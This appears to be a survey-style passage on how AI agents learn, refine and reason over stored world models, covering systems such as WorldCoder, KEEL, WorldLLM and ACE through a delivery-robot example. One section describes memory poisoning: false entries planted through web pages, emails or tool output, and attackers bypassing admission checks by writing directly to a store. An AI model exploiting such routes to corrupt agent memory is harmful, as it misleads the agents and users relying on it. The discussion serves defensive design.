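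The system stops after 50 revisions and keeps the best program so far. The program that explains the most records may not improve with further revision, so the system sometimes revises others. Each program starts with an estimated chance that its next revision will succeed, based on the share of records it explains. In WorldCoder's settings, a program that explains 60% starts at 4/7, or 57%, and one that explains 50% starts at 50%. After one failed revision, the first program's estimate falls to 4/8, the same as the second's. The system chooses which program to revise by drawing randomly around these estimates, so weaker programs also get a turn. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a tree search to guide its revisions.

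WorldCoder relies on GPT-4 to write sensible programs and then requires them to fit the records exactly. Unlike the scoring formula, it does not penalize length. A program that fits the records can still be wrong about situations the agent has not met, just as twelve visits at 17:30 and 18:30 don't show what happens at 18:10.

WorldCoder also requires the program to be optimistic, meaning that it must predict some way for the agent to reach its goal. If the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never earned a reward, GPT-4 may write a reward for touching the key, which gives the agent something to try. On the harder levels of Minigrid, a set of grid puzzles with keys and doors, WorldCoder needed this optimism unless it could carry over knowledge from easier levels. But such an entry is added because it is useful, with no observation to support it, and a reader of the code can't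 tell it from a tested one unless somebody records its status.

#### How much experience they need

Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. WorldCoder built its model over the first 50 actions, and the model also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes.

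However, GPT-4 was already familiar with Sokoban, which dates from 1982, and Tang and colleagues think this was almost certainly an important reason for the fast learning. The written program did help, because familiarity alone was not enough to play well. When the same model chose moves directly, with a method called ReAct, it solved only about 15% of basic levels. Still, the 50 actions are better evidence of how quickly the system can reconstruct a famous game than of how quickly it would work out an unfamiliar one.

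Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replace the single program with hundreds of small ones, each covering one regularity, such as that a player who touches a skull dies. The system turns each program's prediction into a probability, raises it to the power of a weight θ, and multiplies the results:

p(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ · p₂^θ₂ · p₃^θ₃ · …

Suppose one program gives a 90% probability that door A is locked tonight, and another, written after an unusual trip, gives 20%. If both have a weight of 1, the combined probability is 69%. The system then fits the weights to the recorded data. If this lowers the second program's weight to 0.5, the combined probability rises to 82%, and at a weight of 0 it is 90%. The system deletes programs whose weights fall below a threshold, so one bad program need not ruin the combined prediction.

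The tests used two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. For each game, the learner was given a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames that showed how things move but not how to win. It could then take up to 3,000 steps of its own. The baseline was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that has no world model.

| System and game | Experience | Result | Deep reinforcement learning |
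|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder, Sokoban | About 50 actions | Solves basic levels | Over 1 million steps for two-box levels |
| PoE-World, Pong | Under 1,000 frames, then up to 3,000 steps | Loses by 12.3 points | Loses by 21 points after 100,000 steps; wins by 17 after 20 million |
| PoE-World, Montezuma's Revenge | Under 1,000 frames, then up to 3,000 steps | Collects the key, for 100 points | No points after 20 million steps |

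PoE-World learned faster from little data, but it still lost at Pong, and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, it was the only method tested that scored. It also reached the key in a rearranged version of the game for which it had no demonstration. PoE-World wrote more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder, tested on the same game, wrote fewer than 100 and predicted that the player could fly.

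The step counts leave out some human work. Both systems need a list of objects as input, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust the object detector by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. The models were also far from perfect. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly for only 31% of random frames, and planning with the model succeeded in five of nine attempts. Without constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes, planning succeeded in two of nine, although prediction accuracy was almost the same. A model's usefulness can therefore depend on which mistakes it makes as well as how many.

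#### Later code-writing systems

Google DeepMind's *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) gives the language model more help by supplying a game's written rules, which the model turns into a Python simulator that a search program can plan with, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces this approach on a small scale. Its language model received the rules and some sample play, then revised its code until the simulator predicted every checked move correctly. A standard search using the simulator won 29 games of Connect Four and lost one against the same language model choosing moves directly. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total language model fees.

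This learner is closer to a translator, because somebody had already written the rules down. A delivery robot has no such rulebook for its building. As the paper's title suggests, an agent can still lose with a model that passes its checks, because the checks measure how well the model predicts moves, not whether it is good enough to play with.

Programs have a clear advantage over trained networks in predicting long sequences of steps. If a network predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of 20 steps right only about 36% of the time. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that checked programs stayed exact over 20 steps, while the predictions of a language model and a small trained network drifted from the truth. The result applies only where someone can write the state as symbols, and the paper leaves tasks that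 start from pixels to learned models.

### KEEL: separate components for evidence, drafting and admission

Few learners divide the work as explicitly as KEEL, which Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026) present in *Holding a Steady Course*. It learns from a language-model agent's attempts at a series of related computer tasks, without changing the model's weights. The knowledge base holds skills, which are procedures that worked, and lessons, which record failures and sometimes how to avoid them. After each task, a program called the verifier runs a set of checks on the result. KEEL then updates its knowledge in several stages:

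1. The Analyzer compares the checks with the record of what the agent did, and sorts the evidence into passed, failed and unresolved. It also marks whether each stored claim that the agent consulted was supported, contradicted or impossible to assess.
2. The Skill Curator drafts skills from the successes, and the Memory Curator drafts up to two lessons from the failures. Each draft must cite the checks and evidence behind it.
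3. Two managers, which are ordinary deterministic programs, validate the drafts. Nothing enters the knowledge base without passing them.

The Analyzer must treat a passed check as evidence only for what the check tested. If the robot delivers a parcel through door C at 18:30, the delivery supports "the route through C works at 18:30" but not "door A was locked", since the robot never tried A. A failed check does not necessarily show what caused the failure.

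Each claim in a skill has a status. A claim with direct evidence normally enters as provisional, while one about a procedure that only partly succeeded enters as a draft and needs support from another task. A provisional claim becomes confirmed when a later use passes the relevant checks. If the Analyzer finds direct evidence against a claim with at least medium confidence, KEEL hides the claim from the agent but keeps it on record. A corrected version gets a new identifier. Companion keeps no record of its deletions.

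Fan and colleagues tested KEEL on SkillFlow, a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 series. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent passed 44.0% of the tasks with no stored knowledge, 53.6% with SkillFlow's own method of collecting skills, and 65.7% with KEEL. KEEL's gain over no stored knowledge was smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol (6.0 percentage points) and GPT-5.4 (4.2). KEEL did no better than SkillFlow's method on the first task of each series, when there was nothing yet to reuse, but it was 6.2 points better on average on the second to eighth tasks, which suggests that its advantage came from the stored knowledge.

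The extra work raised the estimated cost per task with Opus 4.6 from $0.19 to $0.80. It is unclear how much each part contributes. KEEL passed 63.9% of tasks with lessons alone and 59.0% with skills alone. Adding skills to lessons gained only 1.8 points, or three tasks, which could easily be chance with one attempt per task.

With KEEL, the score of the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell from 37.3% to 28.9%, a loss of 14 tasks. Fan and colleagues suggest that weaker models may misapply the extra material, or that the Analyzer output they produce may be unreliable. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because no run paired a strong Analyzer with a weak agent. In either case, deterministic validation was not enough. A manager can confirm that a lesson cites a failed check, but it relies on the Analyzer to establish that the lesson explains the failure.

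### Who may write, and what the checks catch

Suppose someone tapes a sign to door C that reads "closed for repairs", as a joke, and the robot's learner stores this as an entry. The sign alone would cause only one detour, but the entry may lead the robot to avoid C long after the sign has gone, and a thinker may build a rule on it. The same can happen with false content in a web page, an email or a tool's output, whether it is an honest mistake or someone planted it.

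The scoring formula gives little protection against a determined liar, because twelve planted reports that agree with each other raise a theory's odds just as twelve real visits would.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, reserves its highest level for systems that revise their own world model and validate the changes before using them. Agent memories rarely do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, finds that the literature barely treats validating an entry before it enters the live store as a separate stage. Most of the work the survey covers only filters entries when the agent retrieves them.

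An admission check can admit wrong entries or reject correct ones, and *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives a measure for each error. The contamination rate is the share of stored entries that are wrong. Admission recall is the share of correct candidates that are admitted. Suppose the robot proposes 100 entries, of which 90 are correct. If it admits everything, the contamination rate is 10%. A check that admits 80 correct entries and two wrong ones lowers the rate to 2.4%, with a recall of 89%. A check that admits only one entry, a correct one, has no contamination, but its recall is about 1%.

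*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examines whether closer checking can keep good entries out. It might, because wrongful rejections add up across checks. If entries have to pass five separate checks, and each wrongly rejects 5% of correct entries, about 23% of correct entries will be rejected.

*ConsistencyGate* judges whether an entry is correct by comparing it with the text it came from. This can reveal that a learner garbled its source, but not that the source itself is false. The entry "door C is closed for repairs" matches the joke sign, so the robot needs independent evidence to catch the error, such as the result of pushing the door.

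Designers can also limit who writes entries and which fields they control. The system in *Composite Learning Units* (Radha and Goktas, 2024) updates its knowledge during a learning phase and leaves it unchanged during a reasoning phase, when it solves tasks. *Membrane* (2026), which stores descriptions of attacks on agents, lets a language model write an entry's content but not the fields that determine how much influence the entry has. Ordinary code then rejects entries that fail its checks. According to the paper, an attacker working through the writer would need many coherent fabricated interactions that each pass validation. An attacker who can add entries directly to the store bypasses these checks, and without a provenance signal those entries get the same default influence as any other.

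A legitimate writer can also bring back a fact that somebody has already withdrawn. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents with a store that held both a revoked record and its replacement. Filtering the store eliminated the unsafe actions that agents had based on the revoked record, as long as the agents wrote nothing back. But an agent that has already acted on such a record may save its decision as a new entry. For example, a building manager may withdraw the instruction "use door B for night deliveries" after a robot has stored "tonight's parcels go through B". The robot's own entry is still current, so a filter that looks only for revoked records will let it through. The filter can catch the entry only if the store links the decision back to the instruction.

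## Thinkers: how stored models are refined

A learner checks each entry when it arrives. A thinker goes back to entries already in the store and can do at least six things with them.

| Operation | The robot's case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Derive consequences | "A has a badge reader" and a rule about badge readers give "A is locked at 19:00" | The result repeats any error in the entries it came from |
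| Generalize | Sightings of A and B become "doors lock at 18:00" | The rule may be false for other doors |
| Split a concept | "Doors" becomes "doors with badge readers" and "other doors" | The split may follow the wrong property |
| Find contradictions | The rule implies that C is locked at 19:00, but the robot has found it open | Two entries may only seem to conflict, because they hold under different conditions |
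| Compress | Ten programs that each check the hour now call one shared function | Details may disappear |
| Discard | The thinker deletes the entry on a corridor that builders have walled off | Another entry may still depend on it |

Gao and colleagues call this stage internalization.

### Revising the door rule

After twelve visits to doors A and B, the rule "doors lock at 18:00" was favoured 35 to 1 over "no pattern". The robot then finds door C open at 19:00. The thinker searches the store for a difference between C and the other two doors, and finds an old entry recording that C has no badge reader. It proposes the refined rule "doors with badge readers lock at 18:00, others stay open".

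The refined rule takes 15 bits to write, five more than the old one, because it has to pick one property from a list of 32. It therefore starts at odds of 1 to 32 relative to the old rule. The twelve earlier visits do not change these odds, because both rules predicted them equally well. The open door has a probability of 0.95 under the refined rule and 0.05 under the old one, so it multiplies the odds by 19, to 19/32, or about 0.59 to 1. The old rule is still more probable, which is sensible, since somebody may have propped the door open that evening.

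On another evening the robot finds C open again. The odds in favor of the refined rule are now 19 × 19 / 32, or 11.3 to 1.

| Evidence | Old rule against "no pattern" | Refined rule against "no pattern" | Refined rule against old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve visits to A and B | 35 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.03 to 1 |
| Plus one exception | 3.5 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 0.59 to 1 |
| Plus a second exception | 0.35 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 11.3 to 1 |

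The refined rule also has to beat "no pattern", and after the second exception it does so by 3.9 to 1. That lead depends on the learner having kept its sightings from the twelve old visits, which the robot made before the rule existed. If the learner had deleted them after adopting the old rule, the thinker would have had only the two exceptions to go on, and the refined rule would have trailed "no pattern" by about 570 to 1.

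The sightings still do not show that the badge reader is the right property, because the rule "All doors except C lock at 18:00" predicts them equally well and might take no more bits to write. The thinker should store the refined rule as a candidate until the robot has tried another door that has no reader.

### Working between tasks

A thinker needs only the store, so it can run while the robot is charging. The reasoner has to choose a door within seconds, but nobody is waiting for the thinker. Its results can also serve many later tasks. Suppose it uses 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to work out evening routes, and this saves 500 tokens on each evening delivery. After 20 deliveries it has saved as many tokens as it used, but if nobody sends parcels in the evening, the work is wasted.

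*Sleep-time Compute* (2025) tests this idea with language models that process the background to a question before the question arrives. With this preparation, the models were generally more accurate for the same number of tokens spent on answering, although at some budgets the models without it did slightly better. Preparation also beat pass@k at the same number of answering tokens. Pass@k draws k answers and counts a success if any is right, which makes it a generous baseline because it assumes a perfect checker to pick the right one. However, both comparisons count only the tokens spent after the question arrives, so whether preparation saves computation overall depends on how often the agent uses the results.

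The roles of learner and thinker overlap. Gao and colleagues distinguish them by input. Discovery includes finding regularities in raw data from the environment, while internalization includes finding them in the store and making them fit with its existing contents. The door revision involved both, because a new sighting prompted it and an old entry about badge readers made it possible.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that an AI system built for scientific discovery should explain new observations by combining, refining or extending a library of mechanisms it already has, without learning a new model each time. Such a system would use its thinker for almost every surprising observation. The paper makes a philosophical argument and proposes a design, so it does not show that the approach works better.

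### Soar and DreamCoder: storing what was solved

Some thinkers work on the agent's own solutions. Soar, a cognitive architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, does this with a mechanism called chunking. If Soar controlled the delivery robot, chunking would work like this:

1. At 19:00 the robot has a parcel to deliver, and no rule tells it which route to prefer. Soar calls this an impasse and sets up a subgoal to resolve it.
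2. Within the subgoal, Soar works through the options. Door A has a badge reader and it is after 18:00, so A is locked. C has no reader, so the robot should go through C.
3. Soar traces which facts this result depended on. The hour and the badge readers are among them, but the weight of the parcel is not.
4. It stores a new rule with those facts as conditions: after 18:00, prefer a route whose door has no badge reader to one whose door has one.

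The next evening the rule applies, so there is no impasse. Because the rule refers to badge readers and not door A, it also works for other doors of the same kind. In early experiments with puzzles, rules that Soar formed in one part of a problem shortened its work on later parts of the same problem.

Chunking mostly saves time, and by Dietterich's test, saving time is not learning at the knowledge level. A chunk can still be wrong. It repeats any mistake in the rules behind it, and it can be too general if the reasoning relied on something being absent from memory, such as a report that C was blocked. Having many chunks can also slow a system down, because it has to check their conditions at every step.

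DreamCoder, a system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues that learns to write programs, leaves this work to separate phases that its designers call sleep.

1. While awake, DreamCoder tries to solve a set of tasks by writing a short program for each. It builds the programs from a library of functions, and a neural network suggests which functions to try first.
2. In the first sleep phase, it looks for pieces that its successful programs share, including pieces that become visible only when it rewrites the programs in an equivalent form. It adds a piece to the library if this makes the library and the programs shorter in total.
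3. In the second, it trains the neural network on its solutions and on made-up tasks, which it creates by running random programs from the library.

Suppose an eight-step routine for choosing an evening route occurs in ten of the robot's programs. Writing it out each time takes 80 steps. Making it a library function takes 18, eight for the function and one for each of the ten calls. If the routine occurred in only one program, the function would increase the total from eight steps to nine, so DreamCoder would leave it out.

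Shorter programs are easier to find, so a better library lets DreamCoder solve harder tasks, and the solutions can supply new functions. Starting from simple building blocks, DreamCoder built common tools of functional programming. It also expressed physical laws such as Newton's and Coulomb's using vector operations it had added to its library. People can read the library's functions, but have to work out what each one is for because DreamCoder doesn't give them meaningful names.

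### WorldLLM: proposing, scoring and testing hypotheses

Soar and DreamCoder reorganize solutions that already work. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, deal with hypotheses that may be false. Their system learns to predict what happens in a text game in which water turns seeds into plants, one grown plant feeds a small baby animal, and two feed a large one. The knowledge base is a short list of hypotheses in English, and three components work on it:

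- The Statistician, a language model, receives the hypotheses, the current situation and an action, and gives a probability for what happens next.
- The Scientist, a second copy of the same model, reads recent observations, the current hypotheses and the cases they predicted worst. It then proposes a new list.
- The Experimenter, a small neural network that chooses actions in the game, earns a reward for producing outcomes to which the Statistician gave a low probability.

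A list's score is the sum of the log probabilities that the Statistician gave to what happened. A new list with a higher score always replaces the old one. One with a lower score sometimes does too, which helps the search get out of dead ends. If the score falls by 1, the chance of acceptance is e⁻¹, or about 37%. Each run had 400 rounds, each with 150 observations and five proposals.

The table shows how often the true outcome was among the three outcomes the model rated most likely. For comparison, Levy and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model, training its weights directly on the same observations. They then repeated the test with the game's sentences reworded. For example, "You are standing on the water" became "The water is beneath you".

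| Outcome to predict | No hypotheses | WorldLLM | Fine-tuned | WorldLLM, reworded | Fine-tuned, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to an object | 82% | 100% | 100% | 43% | 88% |
| Holding one object | 100% | 67% | 100% | 30% | 24% |
| Holding two objects | 0% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Growing a plant | 0% | 74% | 100% | 0% | 7% |
| Growing a small animal | 0% | 2% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| Growing a large animal | 0% | 29% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

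The hypotheses helped, since without them the model never predicted that anything would grow. But fine-tuning did better on the original game, and mostly after the rewording too. Levy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a general statement about plants and water should still hold when the wording changes. The figures for growing are rough, because the test had only 21 such cases and results varied widely between the eight runs.

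The hypotheses seem to have transferred so badly because many were copies of single observations, such as "Give the water. Change: The objects transform into the berry." The scoring formula in the section on learners would have penalized such a list, because a general rule is shorter than a dozen examples, but WorldLLM's score ignores length. Levy and colleagues suggest that favoring short hypotheses might help, and they also blame the small language model they used.

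Some accepted hypotheses were false. One list included the claim that giving water to a "gentle creature", such as a cow or an elephant, turns it into the grown animal, although only seeds need water in this game. WorldLLM keeps a list if the whole list improves the Statistician's predictions, and Levy and colleagues say they were not aiming for correct theories. The hypotheses are readable, but being on the list is weak evidence that a hypothesis is true.

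Refinement also became harder over time. At first the system accepted about 20% of the proposed lists, and later about 2%. It scored each list only on the latest observations, so a new list could replace one that had explained earlier observations better. Accuracy also depended on the order in which evidence was collected. On the three kinds of growing, it was 85%, 60% and 54% when a hand-written program collected simple outcomes first and harder ones later, but 29%, 27% and 21% when a program went straight for the hardest outcomes.

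### MatHarness: rebuilding the interpretation from the evidence

An agent that repeatedly revises its latest interpretation can carry an early mistake forward for weeks. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for computational materials science that is designed to prevent this. The agent keeps a record of its experiments, failures and plans, along with claims that it marks as tentative, validated or rejected. It keeps a separate "mental model" containing its current hypotheses, explanations and doubts. It periodically rebuilds this model from the record, without treating its own earlier reasoning as authoritative, so beliefs that have lost their supporting evidence should be dropped.

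Fei and colleagues tested the agent on the open question of how molecules that stick to the surface of a copper–zinc catalyst affect whether zinc atoms move there. Screening 171 configurations with a fast, approximate model suggested that most molecules make little difference. Slower, more accurate calculations then showed that the molecules held zinc back from the surface in 14 of the 17 cases kept for analysis, drew it there in two, and were neutral in one. The agent changed its interpretation and from then on used the fast model only to decide which calculations to run first.

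A later revision resembles the problem with door C. A molecule called formate drew zinc to a flat copper surface and seemed to hold it back from a stepped one, so the agent's draft paper gave the shape of the surface as the cause. A separate auditing component pointed out that the two cases also differed in how much formate covered the surface, 19% against 8%. The agent ran more calculations:

| Surface | Share covered by formate | Change in energy (negative means that zinc is drawn to the surface) |
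|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6% | −0.65 eV |
| Flat | 13% | −0.11 eV |
| Flat | 19% | −0.43 eV |
| Stepped | 4% | −0.12 eV |
| Stepped | 8% | +0.14 eV |

With little formate, both surfaces attracted zinc, and the attraction reversed only on the stepped one as coverage rose. The agent withdrew its claim. A snapshot of its record from partway through the project rightly marks the claim as tentative and lists "facet or coverage" as an open question, but the draft made the claim its centerpiece and left out these caveats.

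This is a single project with 16 human interventions, and it does not show how much the rebuilding contributed. The auditor found the formate mistake, and new calculations settled it. In a separate test, a persistent mental model that included lessons from past failures raised the number of flaws found from 10 to 15 out of 16. But that test measured the effect of having a mental model, and nobody compared a model the agent rebuilds with one it keeps updating. Rebuilding also cannot help if the record is wrong.

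### How rewriting and merging lose knowledge

Unlike MatHarness, many agents have a language model rewrite all their notes after each task. If each rewrite kept 97% of the details, about 40% would be left after thirty rewrites. The loss can also be sudden. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by its sixtieth step, when its accuracy on a set of app-based tasks was 66.7%. At the next step the language model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. Their numbers come from one case and do not show how often it happens.

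They also describe a slower problem they call brevity bias. Systems that repeatedly improve a model's instructions tend to end up with short, general ones, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That instruction could apply to any program and leaves out whatever was particular to the one being tested.

Zhang and colleagues' own system, ACE, stores its notes as separate items and updates them individually, never rewriting the whole text. Each item has an identifier and counters for how often it has helped or misled the agent. One component attempts the tasks, another draws lessons from the attempts, and a third turns the lessons into a few new or changed items, which ordinary code merges into the rest. On average, ACE scored 10.6% above strong alternatives on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. The item-by-item updates account for only part of these gains, which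 reflect the whole design, including the separate component for drawing lessons. ACE also removes items whose wording is very similar, so it could delete a note that differs from another only by stating an exception.

Zhang and colleagues argue that language models do better with long, detailed notes, while Levy and colleagues hope that shorter hypotheses will generalize better. An agent can follow both ideas by storing a short rule along with the sightings behind it. In the door example, the length penalty applied to the rule, and the twelve sightings stayed in the store as evidence. The agent with the 122-token notes did worse because its summary replaced the details.

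Merging does similar damage on a smaller scale. Suppose the store has two entries, "door A is locked after 18:00 on weekdays" and "door B is locked after 18:00, except while the cleaners are in". A thinker merges them into "doors with badge readers are locked after 18:00". The new entry is shorter and usually right, but it now covers weekends, for which there may be no evidence, and the cleaners have disappeared. Gao and colleagues propose rules that any such operation should obey:

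- Every new entry links to the entries it came from.
- Copies of the same report count as one source.
- A merge never combines things with different roles, types or units, such as a route's length in meters and its time in minutes.
- Conditions widen only as far as the evidence does, known exceptions stay, and an inference is never relabeled as an observation.

They add a fifth rule on withdrawing whatever depends on a retracted entry, which the section on corrections discusses. Under these rules, the merged entry would read "Doors with badge readers are locked after 18:00 on weekdays, except B while the cleaners are in." It would link to both originals and remain a candidate. A program can easily check that the links exist. Checking whether the evidence covers a wider condition is much harder and may take a person or another fallible model.

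Gao and colleagues also write down what a thinker should aim for:

maximize E[u(R(T(K), X, q))] − λ·|T(K)|, provided that T obeys the rules above

Here K is the store and T is the thinker's change to it. R is the reasoner's answer to a future question q, given the changed store and supporting records X, and u scores that answer for correctness, evidence and honesty about its status. E averages over the questions agents are likely to ask, |T(K)| is the size of the changed store, and λ sets how much size counts. Without the rules, a thinker could raise its total by deleting the exception about the cleaners, because that saves space and few questions depend on the exception. Nobody knows all the future questions, so Gao and colleagues do not claim that anyone can optimize this formula directly.

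### Is this stage the bottleneck?

Gao and colleagues claim that internalization is the bottleneck in agents that accumulate knowledge. Programs can now extract huge numbers of entries and language models can use them, but few systems do much with the entries in between. Gao and colleagues argue that as a store grows, changes faster and takes in material from more contributors and in more forms, better internalization should bring larger gains for the same resources than more raw knowledge or a longer context would. They do not make this claim for small, carefully edited stores.

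Several reasons have been proposed for why model refinement has lagged behind. An agent with a small store can put the relevant records into its context without refining them. The benefits of refinement come later and often go to somebody else. Most benchmarks measure extraction or final answers, not whether merging records preserved their conditions.

Gao and colleagues accept that having a capable agent do this work on demand may be enough for a single task, but point out that every agent then repeats the work and nobody maintains the conclusions when a source changes. To settle the question, they propose a baseline test that compares a processed store with raw records. Nobody has yet reported running it on a large shared store.

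That test would show whether processing is worth its cost, but not whether it is the bottleneck, meaning the best place to spend the next dollar. Testing that would require starting from the same store, comparing equal spending on more raw records, a longer context and better processing, and repeating the comparison as the store grows. The context-collapse case shows only that processing can matter a great deal.

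## Reasoners: how answers and actions are drawn from the knowledge base

However well a thinker has refined the store, the agent benefits only when its reasoner draws an answer or an action from it. The oldest way to do this is to chain rules together. Suppose that at 18:45 the robot's store holds these entries:

- Rule 1: if door x has a badge reader and it is after 18:00, x is locked.
- Rule 2: if x is locked and the robot has no badge, the robot cannot get through x.
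- Facts: door A has a badge reader, door B has a badge reader, it is after 18:00, and the robot has no badge.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. The reasoner applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The first round gives "A is locked" and "B is locked". The second adds that the robot cannot get through either door, and the third adds nothing, so the reasoner stops.

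Backward chaining starts from a question. To find out whether the robot is unable to get through A, the reasoner looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 2, whose conditions give it two smaller questions. It answers one from the stored fact that the robot has no badge, and the other by applying rule 1 to two more facts. It never considers door B, which makes this method better for single questions in a large store. However, the reasoner can loop unless it keeps a list of the questions it is already working on. For example, given the rule "if x is next to y, then y is next to x", a question about A and B leads to one about B and A, and then back again.

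### Soundness, completeness and running time

A reasoner is sound if everything it derives follows from the entries, and complete if it can derive everything that follows. Each property is easy to achieve alone, because a reasoner that never answers is sound and one that answers yes to every question is complete.

A sound reasoner can reach a false conclusion if an entry it uses is false. If someone has left door B unlocked, the reasoner will still conclude from rule 1 that B is locked. But whenever a sound reasoner reaches a false conclusion, at least one of the entries it used must be false, so a person can look for the mistake among those entries.

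Both kinds of chaining are sound. They are also complete for simple if-then rules like these, provided that backward chaining avoids going in loops, but not when entries contain "or". Suppose the store records that builders have blocked A or C tonight, that the parcel will be late if A is blocked, and that it will be late if C is blocked. It follows that the parcel will be late, but the robot can't apply either rule because it doesn't know either condition to be true.

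A reasoner that handles "or" has to consider many cases. Twenty yes-or-no statements have about a million combinations of true and false, and fifty have about a quadrillion. Modern solvers usually avoid checking most of them, but no known method does so for every problem. Rules with variables add more cases. A rule that mentions three doors can apply in a million ways in a building with 100 doors, and in a billion ways in one with 1,000. In full first-order logic, which allows statements such as "every door has some key that opens it", a complete reasoner will eventually find a proof if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't. To compute exact probabilities, a reasoner may have to add up the probabilities of every combination of the things it doesn't know.

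Designers can restrict what entries may express, accept approximate answers or set a time limit. A time limit makes the reasoner incomplete, so the agent must not store "no proof found" as "false".

### Planning with an explicit model

With a world model, the reasoner can compare routes before the robot sets off. At 18:45, the refined door rule gives a probability of 0.95 that door A is locked and 0.95 that door C is open. The route through A takes 2 minutes if the door opens and 7 if the robot has to go on to C. The route through C takes 5 minutes, plus another 10 if C is shut.

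- Through A: 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 7 = 6.75 minutes on average
- Through C: 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 15 = 5.5 minutes on average

The robot takes C. The figure for A leaves out the chance that C is also shut, and including it would make A look worse.

The robot can also state its reason: A has a badge reader, doors with badge readers lock at 18:00, and trying A would take 1.25 minutes longer on average. Anyone who disagrees can point to the entry they think is wrong and work out whether correcting it would change the choice. A would become the better choice only if the probability that it is locked fell below 70%.

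The robot can use the same entries for other goals. If the parcel has to arrive within 4 minutes, C is always too slow and A works 5% of the time, so the robot should try A. A robot that had learned only the average time of each route would have to make new trips to find this out.

Longer plans bring back the problem of running time. With three choices at each of 20 junctions there are about 3.5 billion plans, so planners have to discard most of them early. Planning also magnifies mistakes in the model, because a planner picks the plan that looks best, and that plan may look best only because the model is wrong about it.

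### Averaging over theories

Both of the 0.95s came from one theory, the refined rule. After the second exception, however, that rule led "no pattern" by only 3.9 to 1 and the old rule by 11.3 to 1. A more cautious reasoner uses all three, with a formula called the posterior predictive:

P(Y|X,D) = Σ P(Y|X,T) · P(T|D)

Y is a possible answer, X is the question and D is the data. The sum is over the theories T, with each prediction weighted by the theory's probability given the data. If these three theories are the only candidates, the odds give the following weights.

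| Theory | P(T\|D) | Probability that C is open at 18:45 |
|---|---|---|
| Refined rule: only doors with badge readers lock | 74% | 0.95 |
| No pattern | 19% | 0.50 |
| Old rule: all doors lock | 7% | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | | 0.80 |

The chance of finding C shut is therefore about 20%, four times what the best theory gives. This can change the decision. Suppose the robot can call a guard, who takes a minute to check C and unlock it if necessary, so that the trip via C takes exactly 6 minutes. The robot should not call if it relies on the refined rule alone, because the expected time via C without the call is 5.5 minutes. But with the average, the expected time is about 7 minutes via C without the call and at least 6.3 via A, so the robot should call.

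The difference is larger for a door the robot has never tried. The theory "all doors except C lock" still fits the sightings as well as the refined rule does. For a new door D with no reader, the refined rule gives a probability of 0.95 that it is open, and the other theory gives 0.05. If the theories are equally long, their average is 0.5, which correctly reflects that the robot doesn't know whether D is open. A reasoner that had to pick one theory would choose arbitrarily and be 95% sure either that D is open or that it isn't.

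Averaging covers only the theories that some analyzer has proposed. If C locks on the last Friday of the month and no theory includes this, the average will be wrong too.

#### Training a network to do the averaging

Three theories are easy to add up, but a realistic model may have millions, each with many unknowns. One alternative is to train a neural network to give approximately the same answers:

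1. A program draws a theory at random according to its weight, so about 74% of draws give the refined rule.
2. It uses the theory to simulate an evening, including the hour and the state of each door.
3. It hides part of the simulation, such as whether C is open, and the network gives a probability for the hidden part.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to what actually happened in the simulation, and the program starts again.

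C would be open in about 80,000 of 100,000 simulated evenings. A network that must give one number for all of them scores best with 0.8, the posterior predictive, even though nobody computed the sum. Most of the computing happens in advance, and a new question then takes a single pass through the network. More simulation can make the network better at reproducing the theories without any new deliveries, but it also reproduces their mistakes. Questions that rarely come up in the simulations may also get poor answers. Scientist AI's inference machine would be a network of this kind.

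The drawback is that people can no longer follow the reasoning. They can still read the theories, but the 0.8 now comes from numerical weights, and no list of steps connects it to particular entries. They can check the network against the exact sum on small questions and against fresh simulations on larger ones, which shows how often it is wrong but not why. Editing a theory also doesn't change the network. If staff remove the badge reader from door A, someone has to update the entry and then retrain the network, unless its designers built it to take the current entries as input.

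### Language models that reason over retrieved entries

Many current agents use a language model as the reasoner. In the simplest design, the model reasons in ordinary prose over the entries a search program retrieves. It can use notes too vague for chaining, but its conclusions are not guaranteed to follow from the entries, and the search may miss the entry that matters. For example, a search for the quickest way to the mail room may not retrieve "door C is shut on public holidays".

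*GroupMemBench* (2026) measured the two kinds of failure separately for agents that had to remember conversations among several people. Depending on the system, the search missed the supporting message on 41% to 79% of questions, and the model had the message but still answered wrongly on 7% to 24%. When the search found the right message, models did at least as well with the original text as with versions rewritten by memory systems, which is consistent with the losses from rewriting described earlier.

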